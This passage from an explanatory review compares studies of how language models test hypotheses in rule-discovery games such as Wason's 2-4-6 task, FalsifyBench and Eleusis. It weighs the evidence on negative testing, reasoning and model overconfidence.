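In each game, a separate copy of the model was given the target, answered the model's questions and labelled its tests as positive or negative. The copy's answers mostly agreed with a human annotator's, and games with a detected wrong answer were not reliably less successful. The labels are a greater concern, because a model that reasons badly may also mislabel tests.

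Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that the share of positive tests means little unless we know how the hypothesis relates to the target. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Mini classify this relation at every test. For almost all models, the hypothesis lay inside the target in more than half of the tests, as the design intended. The exception was GPT-5.2-Chat, the most successful model, whose hypotheses more often partly overlapped the target.

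They also counted how often a test refuted the current hypothesis. The rate ranged from 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. It correlated almost perfectly with the share of negative tests (0.94 in absolute value), as expected when most hypotheses lie inside the target rule. But a higher rate did not always mean more wins. GPT-OSS-20B won fewer games than GPT-5.2-Chat, which had a rate of 50 per cent.

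One of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games shows how this can happen. The target was "artifact", and the starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model tested a gear, a spring and a pulley (yes), then happiness, freedom and velocity (no), then a rock, a tree and a river (no). These are good negative tests. It guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was too narrow, and then learned that a chair, a car and a computer also fitted. "Man-made things" now agreed with every answer, but the model guessed that the words contain the letter "o", which "chair" and "car" do not, and later guessed "non-living things" and "countable nouns". Nine of its 14 tests in this game were negative.

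At least one such spelling rule appeared in 92 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games and 98 per cent of GLM-5's. These percentages are somewhat inflated, because a lost game lasts all 20 turns and gives a model more chances to propose one. Hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the target were also more common in lost games, by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat.

### Do negative tests cause the success?

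Both studies report that models that make more negative tests succeed more often, and both conclude that trying to falsify a hypothesis helps. This conclusion seems right for the games used, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

The design of FalsifyBench partly determines its result. The first guess is usually too narrow, as in Wason's task, so models that test examples outside it must have an advantage. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that negative testing is not always better. The study has no companion set of games in which the first guess is too broad, which would show whether the successful models adapt to the situation or use negative tests regardless.

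The targets in the first study are more mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues describe them as generally broad, and "at least one odd number" fits 87.5 per cent of the possible triples, but "all cube numbers" fits fewer than one in 10,000. Someone who guesses "all even or odd cubes and squares" when the target is "all cube numbers" will learn most from positive tests. The researchers did not track how guesses related to targets, so it is unclear which of the low ratios in their data are mistakes.

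Their own comparison of Qwen3 with and without reasoning is the clearest evidence that something else matters.

| Qwen3 model | Success, answering at once | Success, reasoning first | Negative tests, answering at once | Negative tests, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| 14 billion | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| 32 billion | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

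Reasoning at length raised success at every model size, even though the share of negative tests fell by half or more. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a reduction in confirmation bias cannot explain this gain. Presumably the models drew better conclusions from the answers they got.

Failed games can also lower the score because of how the ratio is calculated. A solved game contributes only the tests made before the model finds the right rule, while a failed game contributes all 45. For the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning, about 94 per cent of the counted tests come from failed games. A model that cannot produce another rule will keep testing the one it has, so its positive tests are as much a result of being stuck as a cause of it.

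In FalsifyBench, too, target difficulty may confound the link between positive tests and losing. Positive tests made up 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50 per cent in those it lost. Differences between models can't explain that gap, but "artifact" was by far the hardest target and also had the most positive tests. The statistical analysis controlled for the model and for wrong answers, but not for the target category.

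The prompt experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the games the same. For the models that reason at length, both prompts raised success and the share of negative tests, but the two did not always move together. With the think-in-opposites prompt, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50 to 59 per cent while its negative-test ratio hardly changed (0.36 to 0.37). The prompt's instruction to look at features one by one may produce better guesses as well as better tests. Since any of 45 free statements could count as a success, more varied guesses would help by themselves.

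Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. The think-in-opposites prompt led the two larger models to run about two negative tests per positive test, up from about one. Success stayed at 79 per cent for one model and rose from 77 to 79 per cent for the other. The researchers think the task had become too easy for strategy to matter, although the models still failed about a fifth of the games. Another possible explanation is that negative tests are mostly useful for discovering rules one has not thought of, and the list had already supplied those.

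More checking can even be harmful when it takes time. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Further training made the model check its rules far more often, but it completed fewer new levels in the same time. A separate experiment returned to moments where the model had misread its evidence. In one game, seven or eight of 16 replies took the right next step without help, compared with three when the model was advised to check and 15 when it was given a note stating the missed fact. The advice to check was about as useful as the similar bare instruction to disconfirm that psychologists gave people.

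Familiarity with the puzzle complicates all of these results. Jhaveri and colleagues changed the numbers and the rules but kept much of Wason's wording, including the example "all numbers above (or below) 50". A model that recognises the puzzle may recall its standard lesson, that the rule is broader than it looks. Using words makes the puzzle harder to recognise but does not hide its structure. Neither study measured how much familiarity helped the models.

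### Confidence, and models since

Neither study collected confidence ratings from the models, so the best evidence on overconfidence comes from the card game Eleusis. Gorman had used a version of the game with students. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had models play a card, state a rule and rate their confidence on every turn. Models lost two points for a wrong guess and one for each turn of delay, so a model should guess once it is at least 67 per cent sure.

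The updated version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covers 15 models and 26 rules. Most models were badly overconfident. When they gave a rule an 80 per cent chance of being right, it was often right only about 20 per cent of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that is confident in the right rule soon guesses it and ends the round, while one that is confident in a wrong rule may repeat it for many turns. Most models also waited to guess until they reported 80 or 90 per cent confidence, which partly made up for their overconfidence.

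GPT 5.2 Pro was the exception, with confidence close to its accuracy, and it eventually solved 97 per cent of its rounds. After reaching the right rule, it waited an average of 4.6 turns before announcing it, the opposite of the mistake Wason's students made. Louapre did not analyse which cards the models chose to play, so the results can't be used to assess positive testing.

Stronger models than any in these studies have since appeared, so the success rates describe only the models tested. The rise from 28 per cent for the best model in 2024 to 97 per cent in 2026 somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the games differ and Eleusis allowed repeated guesses. Models that find simple rules may also still fail at richer problems. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) describes a game in which leading models experimented with simulated drones to find out why some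 survive a battle. The models refined their designs but rarely found the reason.

The rule-discovery studies show that many models favour positive tests. None of the studies had people play the same games under the same conditions, so they don't show whether models favour such tests more or less than people do.
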